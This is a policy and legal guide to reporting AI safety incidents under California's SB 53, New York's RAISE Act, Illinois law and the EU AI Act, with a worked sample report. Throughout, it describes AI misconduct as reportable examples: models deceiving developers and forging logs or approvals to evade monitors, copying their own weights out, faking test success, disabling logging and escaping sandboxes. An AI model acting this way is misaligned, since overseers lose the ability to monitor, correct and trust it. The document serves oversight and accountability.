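# Government portals for public reporting of AI safety incidents and developer wrongdoing

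## What government reporting channels exist and who may use them

A government reporting channel for AI is a web portal, form or hotline through which people can tell a public authority, without going through the developer, that an AI model has caused or nearly caused harm or that its developer has broken the law. California and the European Union have opened such channels since 2025, and New York's law requires one from 2027. Most are part of laws on "frontier" AI, the largest general models from companies such as OpenAI and Google, and the definitions in those laws determine which reports an authority will accept.

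California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to accept reports from developers and the public. New York's counterpart, the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has enacted a third law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with the other two because all three deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models, runs three separate tools. It gained its enforcement powers over those providers on August 2, 2026, and sent them its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from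 the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026).

The American laws grew out of concern about disasters. Much of what goes wrong with models is less severe, such as when a model deceives someone, cheats on a task or bypasses a restriction without anyone getting hurt. Whether the reporting channels will record these failures too, or only events with casualties, depends mostly on how incidents are defined.

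### Why report to a government at all

The obvious place to report a misbehaving model is the company that made it, because the company can read the logs, reproduce the fault and change the model. A state office usually cannot do any of these. SB 53 requires each frontier developer to publish, with every new model, a way for people to contact it. But the statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, does not require the company to answer outsiders' messages or count them. Nor does the company have to pass a message on, unless it reveals an event that the law already requires the company to report.

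Companies were doing little of this voluntarily. Just before SB 53 took effect, the news site CalMatters cited a study of 13 companies by Rishi Bommasani's group at Stanford, which found that only three regularly carried out incident reports. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a review of company commitments, found no serious-incident framework at Google DeepMind. It did find a published aim to share information with authorities if a model reached one of Google's capability thresholds and posed an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, which leaves Google to judge when a risk is material. Both findings are about a year old, and practice may have improved under the new law.

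Developers also control most of what the public reads about their models. SB 53 requires them to publish some information, but they may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security if they describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. An employee who believes her employer has lied about a model's dangers may not want to report to the employer first, even though SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal process for such disclosures and give monthly updates to the person who made them.

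*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California should implement SB 53, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, because they hold much of the expertise, while public bodies check their claims. Reports from people outside management give the state something to check those claims against. The need for such reports has also become less theoretical. When SB 53 was about to take effect, CalMatters described models that deceive their operators or act on their own as largely hypothetical. By November 2026, *Trust but Verify* was citing documented cases in which models exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases.

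Reporting an incident to the government does not by itself make it public or lead to a remedy. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. Bommasani told CalMatters that SB 53's effect would depend heavily on the agencies that enforce it and on their resources. Resources are thin in Europe too. The evaluation unit in Brussels had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

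### Incidents, behaviors and wrongdoing

People who want to "report an AI problem" may have any of three things in mind, and the channels treat them very differently.

An incident is a specific event in which a model did something or someone did something with it. A behavior is something a model tends to do across many conversations or test runs, and often no single one is worth reporting. Wrongdoing is a company's breach of a rule, and it can occur without an incident or a badly behaved model. For example, a large developer that never publishes the safety framework SB 53 requires has broken the law even if its models are harmless.

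A single episode can involve an incident, a behavior and wrongdoing. Suppose a company's coding agent switches off the logging on a server to finish a job faster, the engineers find out, and management decides to keep quiet. The switched-off log is an incident, and the agent's tendency to switch off logs that get in its way is a behavior. Management's silence is wrongdoing if the event met the legal definition of a reportable one, and otherwise it is probably just bad practice. In California, the incident would be reported to Cal OES and the wrongdoing to the Attorney General, but no office is specifically responsible for reports of the behavior. The closest fit is one of SB 53's four categories of "critical safety incident", which covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, but only with evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk.

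Some further vocabulary helps to sort the cases:

- **Behavioral misalignment** means that a model acts in ways its developer did not intend, whether or not anyone is hurt. A model that cannot fix a bug, rewrites the test so that the bug no longer shows, and then announces success is misaligned in this sense.
- **Acute harm** means a datable event with an identifiable injury, death or large loss. If a model running factory equipment restarts a press while a worker's hand is inside it, that is acute harm.
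- A **near miss** is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. In July 2026 Stan reported that an OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An intrusion of that sort is a near miss if it ends without serious damage.

Reporting forms work well for acute harm, which has a date, a place and a victim, but less well for misalignment, which often has none of these. For example, SB 53 requires every incident report to include the date of the incident, and it is unclear what date a user should enter if a chatbot has flattered her for six months.

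### Developers, insiders and outsiders

Reporting rules also depend on a person's tie to the company. SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and the RAISE Act requires them to report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. Cal OES "shall review" reports from developers, but only "may review" those from the public.

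Employees who report voluntarily risk their jobs. SB 53 protects only "covered employees", which it defines narrowly as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who overhears something alarming therefore has to rely on California's general whistleblower statute. The law protects disclosures only to the Attorney General, a federal authority, and certain people inside the company. It doesn't cover reports to Cal OES, so a safety researcher who files through the public portal instead of going to the Attorney General would also have to rely on the general statute.

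An outsider is anyone with no tie to the company, such as a user, an academic, a journalist, or a relative of someone who was hurt. Outsiders have no duty to report and rarely have access to the evidence needed to prove a case.

Developers hire outside firms to test their models for dangerous abilities, and these testers may know more about a model's worst behavior than most of the developer's staff. Yet California in effect treats them as outsiders. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the act does not protect them from retaliation if they make a report or take part in a government investigation. The EU describes the people who may use its whistleblower tool as "professionally connected", which seems broad enough to include these testers.

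### Which companies and models the laws cover

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses) whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would take about 116 days to reach that threshold. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

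Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue. CalMatters wrote that the law only targets companies with revenue above $500 million, but that limit applies to the duty to publish a safety framework, not the duty to report incidents. The act's civil penalty, up to $1 million per violation, also applies only to large frontier developers. A start-up with little revenue that trained a frontier model would therefore have to report an incident but would face no penalty under the act for failing to.

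SB 53's whistleblower provisions cover foundation models, a broader category than the frontier models covered by the rest of the act, including its incident-reporting provisions. A covered employee can therefore report a danger from one of her company's smaller models, as long as the company has also trained a frontier model.

New York copied both thresholds. The bill text from the New York State Senate limits the act to frontier models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, and it exempts accredited New York universities doing academic research. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that neither the statute nor the state's announcement names a company or product. Outsiders therefore have trouble telling who is covered, because they can't see how much computation went into a model. SB 53 requires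 California's Department of Technology to consider, when it proposes updates to the definitions each year, whether people other than the developer can verify them. For now, a reasonable clue is whether the company has published a frontier safety framework or a transparency report under one of these laws.

The EU AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, regardless of the provider's revenue or location. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat training compute of 10^23 operations, together with the ability to generate language, images or video, as an indication that a model is general-purpose. Above 10^25 operations, Article 51 of the Act as adopted in 2024 presumes that the model carries "systemic risk", which brings extra duties to assess and reduce risks and to report serious incidents. This threshold is a tenth of California's, so a model trained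 with 3 × 10^25 operations could carry the Act's heaviest duties without counting as a frontier model under California law.

### The channels compared

| Authority and channel | Who may file | About what | Anonymously? | Since when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES, SB 53 portal | Frontier developers (who must) and any member of the public | Critical safety incidents; large developers also send risk summaries | Confidential, with no promise of anonymity | Law in force January 1, 2026 |
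| California Attorney General | Covered employees of frontier developers | Serious danger from catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | No rule in SB 53 | Law in force January 1, 2026 |
| New York Department of Financial Services, RAISE Act reporting | Frontier developers (who must) and any member of the public | Critical safety incidents | No rule in the RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 |
| New York Attorney General, whistleblower portal | Workers and others with inside knowledge | Unsafe or illegal conduct in developing AI | Yes | Alert to AI workers in September 2026 |
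| EU AI Office, Whistleblower Tool | People professionally connected to a provider or deployer | Violations of the AI Act | Yes | November 2025 |
| EU AI Office, Complaint Tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems under the AI Office's exclusive competence | No | Open by December 2026 |
| EU AI Office, downstream channel | Companies that build on another provider's general-purpose model | That provider's duties under the AI Act | Not specified | Open by December 2026 |

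New York's portal offers anonymous reporting, while California's offers only confidentiality. On its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, Cal OES invites developers and members of the public to file reports "confidentially", which means that it will protect what it receives. In September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James urged AI workers to use her office's portal, where complaints are confidential and can be anonymous, according to the local news report *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). James wanted reports of conduct that may break any state or federal law, so the portal can take matters well outside the RAISE Act.

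New York's incident channel, by contrast, is still mostly a plan. The Department of Financial Services has set up an office called DIGIT, which will oversee incident reporting, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). On November 10, 2026, DIGIT launched a portal for large developers to register, but the statute also requires a mechanism that both developers and the public can use to report incidents.

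The European Commission reserves the EU whistleblower tool for people "professionally connected" to providers of general-purpose models or of AI systems within the AI Office's remit. Its complaint page also includes people connected to deployers, the organisations that put AI systems to use. The tool can be mistaken for a general tip line, partly because short accounts describe it alongside the other two tools. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*, for example, begins by saying that individuals, organisations and people working in the AI sector can all report, which is true only of the three tools taken together. A university researcher who finds a model behaving deceptively in her experiments, and who has no working relationship with the provider or a deployer, fits neither of the Commission's descriptions. She can still use the complaint tool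 under her own name, but it isn't open to complaints about Articles 53 to 55 of the Act, which set out what providers of general-purpose models must do.

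## Deciding whether an event is a reportable incident under US state law

Cal OES's portal is for one kind of event, which SB 53 calls a critical safety incident. That definition is the law's trigger, the test an event must meet before it counts as reportable. The same test applies to developers and the public, and whoever files has to explain why the event meets it. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lists four categories, any one of which is enough:

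1. Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or tampering with or theft of them, results in death or bodily injury. (The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them, and enough hardware, can run the model.)
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and harm results.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and it must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

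The act requires developers to report incidents involving frontier models and encourages them to report incidents involving other models. An incident involving a frontier model is reportable if stolen or altered weights or a loss of control caused a death or physical injury, even one broken wrist. Deaths and injuries with any other cause, and damage to property alone, count only if a catastrophic risk has materialized, which means roughly more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in losses. An event that caused none of these harms is reportable only if it fits the deception category.

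The categories for weights, catastrophic risk and loss of control all require actual harm, so a near miss doesn't qualify. Stealing the weights of even the world's most capable model is not a critical safety incident until someone is injured. The developer may have no way of knowing about the injury, because the thief can run the copy on machines the developer can't see. Property losses count only if they are enormous. If an agent escaped its operator's control and destroyed $900 million worth of a bank's records without injuring anyone, its developer would not have to report it unless the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the fourth category describes.

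SB 53 does not define "loss of control". A model that runs a chemical plant, ignores a command to stop and burns a worker is a clear case. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice despite its training is harder to classify, since the developer can still switch it off but has failed to make it behave as intended.

The act's whistleblower part has its own, slightly wider definition of a critical safety incident, which also includes theft of model weights that results in property damage. This definition helps determine which employees the act protects, but it does not change what developers must report to Cal OES.

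### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The definition of catastrophic risk combines a scale of harm with a list of things the model must be doing. The scale is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property losses above $1 billion, and all of it must come from a single incident. The developer's work on the model, or its storage, use or release of the model, must materially contribute to the harm. In the incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

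- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude some very large harms. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step through a cyberattack that costs hospitals $2 billion, the attack falls outside the second item because the gang supervised the model, and the model has not evaded its user. If a model gives slightly wrong dosing advice to thousands of patients and 60 of them die over a year, the deaths do not come from a single incident, and bad advice is not on the list. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", so a developer could argue that an event nobody anticipated falls outside the definition even if it killed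 many people.

SB 53 excludes three kinds of risk. A risk does not count if it comes from information that people can find in much the same form somewhere other than a foundation model. It also does not count if it comes from lawful activity of the federal government, or from harm caused by a model combined with other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Under a separate clause, a fall in the value of equity is not property damage, so a $100 billion drop in the value of a developer's shares after an accident would not count toward the $1 billion threshold.

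It is less clear whether a catastrophic risk has materialized when an event of the listed kind falls below the numerical threshold, for example when a model helps a group make a nerve agent and the attack kills 12 people. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, treats the threshold as part of what the category requires, which would mean that no catastrophic risk has materialized. That is probably the more natural reading. But one could argue that the attack realized a risk of mass death and that the 12 deaths are the resulting harm. SB 53 directs courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, which helps that argument a little.

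### Deception of the developer, element by element

Only the deception category can cover an event in which nobody loses anything, so it matters most for behavioral misalignment. An event must satisfy all five of the category's elements, and the developer holds most of the evidence.

| Element | Evidence that would show it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques | Forged logs, false accounts of its own actions, written reasoning that sets out the deception | The developer; users have only their own conversations |
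| It used them against its developer | Records of which employee or automated monitor received the false information | The developer |
| It did so to subvert controls or monitoring | A description of the control and a record of how the model tried to get past it | The developer and any outside testers it gave access |
| This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior | The test plan, or records showing that the model was doing ordinary work | The developer; sometimes a customer |
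| The manner demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Assessments of what the model could do if it got free of its controls | The developer; Cal OES receives summaries of some assessments from large developers |

SB 53 does not define deception either. Arnold and Llerena point out that the concept is hard to define if it depends on an AI agent's intentions. A model that finds an unguarded route to the internet and openly takes it has evaded a limit, but it may not have deceived anyone. Deception is much easier to argue if the model also rewrote the log.

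The requirement that the model deceive its developer excludes most of the deception the public sees. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill for a July hearing, cites a lie by OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example of deception. During testing, the model tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to block bots, and claimed to be a human with impaired vision. California's enacted definition would not make this reportable, because the model deceived the worker and not OpenAI. Even a full transcript of a model lying to a user may not show that it deceived its developer.

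The deception must also serve to subvert controls or monitoring, such as permission limits, filters or an isolated test environment. A model that falsely tells its developer it has finished a piece of code probably doesn't meet this requirement, because it has misled the developer only about its work. The words "to subvert" seem to describe a purpose, in which case a failed attempt would count too.

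Developers often stage tests to find out whether a model will deceive them, and they need not report a model that does so in such a test. The statute's exclusion for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception. Arnold and Llerena argue that a test of hacking skill is not designed to elicit deception of the developer, so the exclusion arguably does not apply to the evaluation OpenAI was running when its models broke into Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the law as expressly excluding that kind of evaluation, but Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the text.

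Catastrophic risk is usually the hardest element to show. A model that subverts its developer's controls is at least close to "evading the control of its frontier developer", which is qualifying conduct. But the report has to connect a forged log or a disabled monitor to a plausible incident with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The statute also sets no baseline for measuring "increased" risk. Arnold and Llerena note that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the potential consequences somewhat, and that an incident with small losses and no injuries is far from mass harm.

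### Two invented cases

Suppose a developer uses an unreleased frontier model to maintain its computing cluster. The model copies its weights to a rented server outside the company and edits the transfer logs to make the traffic look like a routine backup. Two weeks later, an engineer notices that a counter on a network switch doesn't match the logs, and finds the copy. The theft of the weights is not reportable in itself, because nobody has been injured.

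The deception is a reportable incident. While doing its ordinary job, the model falsified logs that the developer's security staff relied on, which hid the transfer from the company's monitoring. The company had concluded in its latest risk assessment that the model could attack a power grid without human help, and it could now neither monitor nor shut down the transferred copy. That should be enough to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it.

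At another company, a frontier model is rebuilding the ordering page for the staff cafeteria. An automated monitor has to approve every change, and it is slow, so the model forges an approval and publishes the page. The model has deceived its developer to subvert a control during ordinary work. Catastrophic risk is the only requirement the event does not meet, because a faulty lunch menu endangers no one, so the company does not have to report it.

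An engineer there might object that a model that forges approvals for a menu may also forge them for something dangerous, so the episode does demonstrate increased risk. The objection is reasonable, and SB 53 has no rule for settling it. The developer makes the initial decision and may well prefer not to report.

### How the definition changed during drafting

The forged cafeteria approval would have been reportable under an earlier version of SB 53. In a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, State Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments that made the bill a transparency law for the largest AI companies. According to the committee's July analysis, unauthorized access to weights was then reportable whether or not it led to an injury, and loss of control was reportable if it caused someone financial loss or property damage. A model's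 deception of its developer to subvert the developer's controls was reportable without any showing of catastrophic risk, unless it occurred in a test designed to elicit it.

Catastrophic risk then meant death or serious injury to more than 100 people. The amendments set out in the July analysis cut the number to 50. They also added a fifth category of incident, which would have required a developer to report the first time a model reached a danger threshold in the developer's own safety plan.

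Legislators kept the lower number, but most of their later changes narrowed the bill. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the narrowing changes made to address opponents' concerns, including limiting some incident categories to events that "actually result in harm". Legislators also removed the fifth category and counted deception only if it involved materially increased catastrophic risk. They narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk as well. The July draft covered a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as a single incident, and it included models that merely assisted in a cyberattack. It also applied to crimes committed with "limited human intervention", whereas the final text covers them only if there was no meaningful human oversight. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the law was weakened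 after lobbying by the tech industry.

### Whether New York and Illinois use the same test

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul wanted something closer to California's law. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, she reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, agreed on a compromise that replaced much of the bill. Hochul signed the resulting amendment on March 27, 2026. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the amendment aligned "some key definitions" with California's.

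California, New York and Illinois appear to define "critical safety incident" identically (Arnold and Llerena, July 2026). An event that does not meet the definition in one state should therefore not meet it in the other two. *Section 1422* (New York State Senate, 2026), the reporting provision in New York's amended law, requires the same four pieces of information as California's.

Identical wording in the New York and California laws may still lead to different results over time. New York's law lets DIGIT, the office that will oversee incident reporting there, make rules. If that power extends to the definitions, DIGIT could clarify terms such as "deceptive techniques". California's law leaves less room for this because the updates that its Department of Technology proposes each year concern which models and developers the act covers, not the definitions of critical safety incidents or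 catastrophic risk. Changing those definitions would take a new act of the legislature, although a spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom told the news site Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

### Few reports or early warnings

The main argument for a narrow trigger is that it keeps reports few and serious. Cal OES told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". The agency must review every report a developer files, so many minor reports would take time away from the grave ones. Companies also want certainty, because the state can penalize a large developer for failing to report. In a letter that appears in the committee's September analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days.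 A trigger that depends on a death or an injury reduces that problem, since such events are hard to overlook.

Arnold and Llerena reply that if only disasters are reportable, the government will learn little new from the reports. They also argue that the deception category is circular, because a company often can't tell whether an episode was deceptive, or whether it increased the risk to the public, without the kind of investigation that a report is supposed to prompt. The legislature's findings in SB 53 support earlier reporting. In them, the legislature describes incident reports as a way for the government to respond if models develop advanced capabilities that "may pose a threat to the public", and a category that requires an injury serves that purpose poorly.

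The narrow trigger also makes it hard to tell whether companies are obeying the law. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told legislators in August 2026 that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold". At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. A developer that reports nothing may have had no incidents, or it may have decided that none of them met the catastrophic risk threshold.

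Reports require little work, which weakens the concern about burden. California's form requires only a date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. A company that has caught its model forging logs will already have most of this information, so making more kinds of events reportable would mainly add work for Cal OES. The concern about certainty is more serious, but it does not justify every way the definition was narrowed. Theft of a model's weights is a fairly clear event even when nobody is injured, and the July draft would have made it reportable.

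## Filing an incident report with California, New York or Illinois

Anyone can file an incident report through California's reporting portal without waiting for the developer to act. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center, a unit of Cal OES, has a web page that links to the portal. Large frontier developers also use the portal to send Cal OES summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of frontier models. These are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer gives the agency in writing.

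Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, requires the incident form to cover four items:

1. the date of the incident;
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
3. a "short and plain statement" describing it;
4. whether it involved internal use of a frontier model.

These are a minimum, so Cal OES can ask for more. They don't include the name of the model or its developer, any evidence, or contact details for the person filing, though a useful report will probably contain all of those.

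### A sample report from a member of the public

Suppose a city water plant uses a maintenance agent that runs on Tern 4, a model from a developer called Larkfield. (The plant, the model and the company are invented.) An engineer at the plant compares two logs, finds that they differ, and fills in the form:

> Date: October 6, 2026, about 2:15 a.m.
>
> Why it qualifies: The model deceived its developer, Larkfield, to get around Larkfield's monitoring. It was doing routine maintenance, not taking a test. The plant serves 400,000 people, and a hidden change to their water might have seriously injured more than 50 of them.
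>
> Description: Our maintenance agent, which runs on Larkfield's Tern 4, raised the lye dose in the drinking water above our limit. It then sent Larkfield's safety monitor an activity log that left out the change. An operator saw the acidity reading and restored the dose within 25 minutes. Nobody fell ill. I can send both logs.
>
> Internal use: No. We are a customer of Larkfield.

The date is easy to give here because the logs have timestamps. If the agent had been misreporting its work for weeks, she could give the date of the clearest episode and mention the others in the description. A developer's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of the incident, but the four items do not include the discovery date. A developer's report could therefore satisfy the statute without showing whether the company met the deadline.

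The reasons are much harder to give, because they amount to a legal argument. The engineer has to see that only the deception category could fit, and then show that her facts meet every element of it. She has good evidence for part of this, since the two logs differ and the agent was doing ordinary work at the time, but she has had to infer the rest. She knows what her plant's server sent to Larkfield, but Larkfield may have had the true figures from another source. A bug may have dropped the change from the log, in which case the model did not deceive anyone. She also can't confirm that Tern 4 was trained with enough computation to count as a frontier model.

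Her sentence about the 400,000 customers is the weakest part. She needs it to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, but a reviewer could answer that the plant's own gauge exposed the change in 25 minutes. The argument would be stronger if the same agent ran dozens of other plants, but she doesn't know whether it does, though Larkfield would.

She should file anyway. The statute requires reasons, not proof, and SB 53 sets no penalty for a member of the public who gets the definition wrong. She should separate what she saw from what she infers, for example by writing "I believe the agent left the change out to avoid Larkfield's monitor, but I can't rule out a fault in the logging." This makes the report a little less forceful but shows a reviewer which records to request from Larkfield.

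Asking for reasons makes people look at the definition before they file, which should keep complaints about rude or inaccurate chatbots away from an emergency agency. It also gives the reviewer a claim to check. But while the brother of a man injured by an out-of-control model can give his reasons in one sentence, someone with evidence of deception has to make an argument about a company's monitoring and the chance of mass casualties. The statute has no rule for how Cal OES should handle a report with alarming facts and a poor legal argument. A reviewer who knows the law could supply the missing argument in a few minutes, or set the report aside.

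The description should be as factual as possible, and it is a good place to name the model and developer. The engineer also offers her logs, but Cal OES will have no way to request the logs if she leaves no contact details.

"Internal use" means the developer's own use of a model, such as writing code or running experiments, sometimes long before the public gets access. An outsider will almost always answer no, but "unknown" is better than a guess if they aren't sure. The question matters more for developers' reports, since customers can't see an unreleased model misbehave. SB 53 requires Cal OES to restrict access to reports about internal use to staff with a specific need to know.

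### What Cal OES does with the report

Cal OES must review reports from developers, but it doesn't have to review reports from the public. The reporting section sets no deadline for reviewing either kind, and it doesn't require the agency to acknowledge a report, contact the person who filed it, or investigate. If Larkfield reported the episode at the water plant, Cal OES would have to read the report, but it could leave a report from the engineer unread.

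There is a reasonable case for this discretion, since many people have opinions about AI and a public form could attract thousands of complaints. But the statute also doesn't require Cal OES to count the public reports it receives, even though counting them would take almost no staff time.

The public-records exemption covers reports from the public as well as from developers, so a journalist would have no right to see the engineer's report. The exemption does not stop her from publishing it herself, but her contract with her employer or the plant's contract with Larkfield might.

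Cal OES or the Attorney General may pass an incident report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. The statute permits this sharing but doesn't require it, although CalMatters wrote that reports "will be shared" with legislators and the governor. So the engineer's report could reach a state agency that regulates drinking water, which would probably be the best outcome for her, or it might not be shared at all.

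### The annual report

Cal OES will send the legislature and the governor an annual report, which will be the only regular account of these incidents available outside the agency. The report must contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about critical safety incidents that Cal OES has reviewed since the previous report. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

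Under the statute, the annual report covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, although CalMatters described it as a report on incidents that the agency "receives" from the public and developers. If nobody reads the engineer's report, the annual report need not count it. The annual report may also leave it out if a reviewer decides that the risk was too small for the event to be a critical safety incident. If the reviewer accepts her argument, the annual report will include the event in a total, without naming Larkfield or Tern 4.

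A total of zero would therefore be hard to interpret. It could mean that nobody filed a report, that Cal OES did not read the public's reports, or that it read them and found that none met the definition. The statute does not prohibit Cal OES from adding the numbers of reports it received and rejected, which would make the document far more useful.

The first report is due on January 1, 2027. The state's register of agency reports, State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed nothing filed as of August 2026, which is unsurprising so early. Cal OES has a history of finishing its post-disaster reviews late. Its review of a 2021 oil spill in Orange County was still in progress when the news site LAist looked into the delays, and the agency said completion times vary with the scale and number of reviews. A summary of a few AI incidents should be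 much quicker to write than those reviews.

Cal OES does not appear to have published how many reports it has received through the portal or how many people are assigned to read them. In August, its list of *Reports to the Legislature* had no entry on AI incidents. The list does include a report on the Cybersecurity Integration Center's spending and activities, but it covers the 2023–24 fiscal year, before the legislature passed SB 53. A later edition might show what the portal costs to run.

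### From the Attorney General to Cal OES

Under the July 2025 draft of SB 53, developers and the public would have reported incidents to the Attorney General. The form had three items and lacked the question about internal use. In its July analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also proposed an amendment under which the Attorney General would publish an annual summary of "all critical incident and whistleblower reports". If the amendment's wording matched that description, the published total would have included every report from the public, even those nobody had read.

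By September, the bill sent incident reports to Cal OES and limited the annual summary to incidents the agency had reviewed. Employees' reports stayed with the Attorney General. The committee did not list the move among the concessions to opponents in its September analysis, so the reason is unclear.

One advantage of the move is that Cal OES is used to handling emergencies and already houses the state's cybersecurity center. A company may also speak more freely to an emergency office than to the lawyers who could sue it. The drawback is that only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, and he will see an incident report only if Cal OES chooses to send it to him. If the engineer's logs showed that Larkfield had known about the agent's omissions for months and reported nothing, Cal OES would have evidence of a violation but couldn't bring the case.

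### Deadlines for developers

Members of the public don't have to file a report, and they have no deadline if they do. Developers have 15 days to file but may amend their reports if they learn more, which partly addresses the complaint that companies won't know all the facts so early.

If the developer discovers that the incident poses "an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", the deadline shortens to 24 hours. The developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency with jurisdiction, which need not be Cal OES. In the water plant case, if Larkfield had spotted the false log while the lye dose was still rising, the obvious choice would have been the city's emergency services.

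The 24-hour rule applies only to a danger that is already a critical safety incident. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights, and the developer learns that they plan to use the model in a nerve-agent attack the following week. Because nobody has been hurt yet, SB 53 does not require the developer to warn anyone unless the model has also deceived the developer. Most companies would surely call the police, and other laws may require it. But the rule seems to leave out cases where an urgent warning would be most useful.

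SB 53 could also let developers satisfy the law without reporting to California. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares its intent to follow the federal standard then complies with California's reporting rules by meeting that standard, even if it does not require a report to the state. Cal OES might then learn of an incident only from the public or a federal agency.

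### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois will also accept incident reports from the public. Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as New York's law, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. Both laws copy California's four items, so the engineer could send the same text to all three states if the episode happened next year. None of the three reporting provisions limits "a member of the public" to residents of the state.

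| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the public files | Cal OES | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Where developers file | Cal OES | DIGIT | The same agency and the Attorney General |
| Developer's deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from having facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours from having facts that support a reasonable belief |
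| Review of developers' reports | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory, for both offices |
| Review of the public's reports | Optional | Optional | Optional, for both offices |
| Open to public-records requests? | No | No | No |
| First annual report | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 | By January 1, 2029 |

California's 15-day deadline and the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois can start at different times, so reports on the same incident can be due more than 12 days apart. Suppose a developer's engineers find a falsified log on March 1, 2027, and its lawyers conclude on March 20 that the event was a critical safety incident. In California, the company could argue that it only discovered the incident on March 20, which would make its report due on April 4. In New York and Illinois, the report was due on March 4 if the log already supported a reasonable belief on March 1. Waiting for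 certainty is therefore much harder to justify in those two states. New York and Illinois also have the 24-hour rule for imminent danger, with the same gap as California's.

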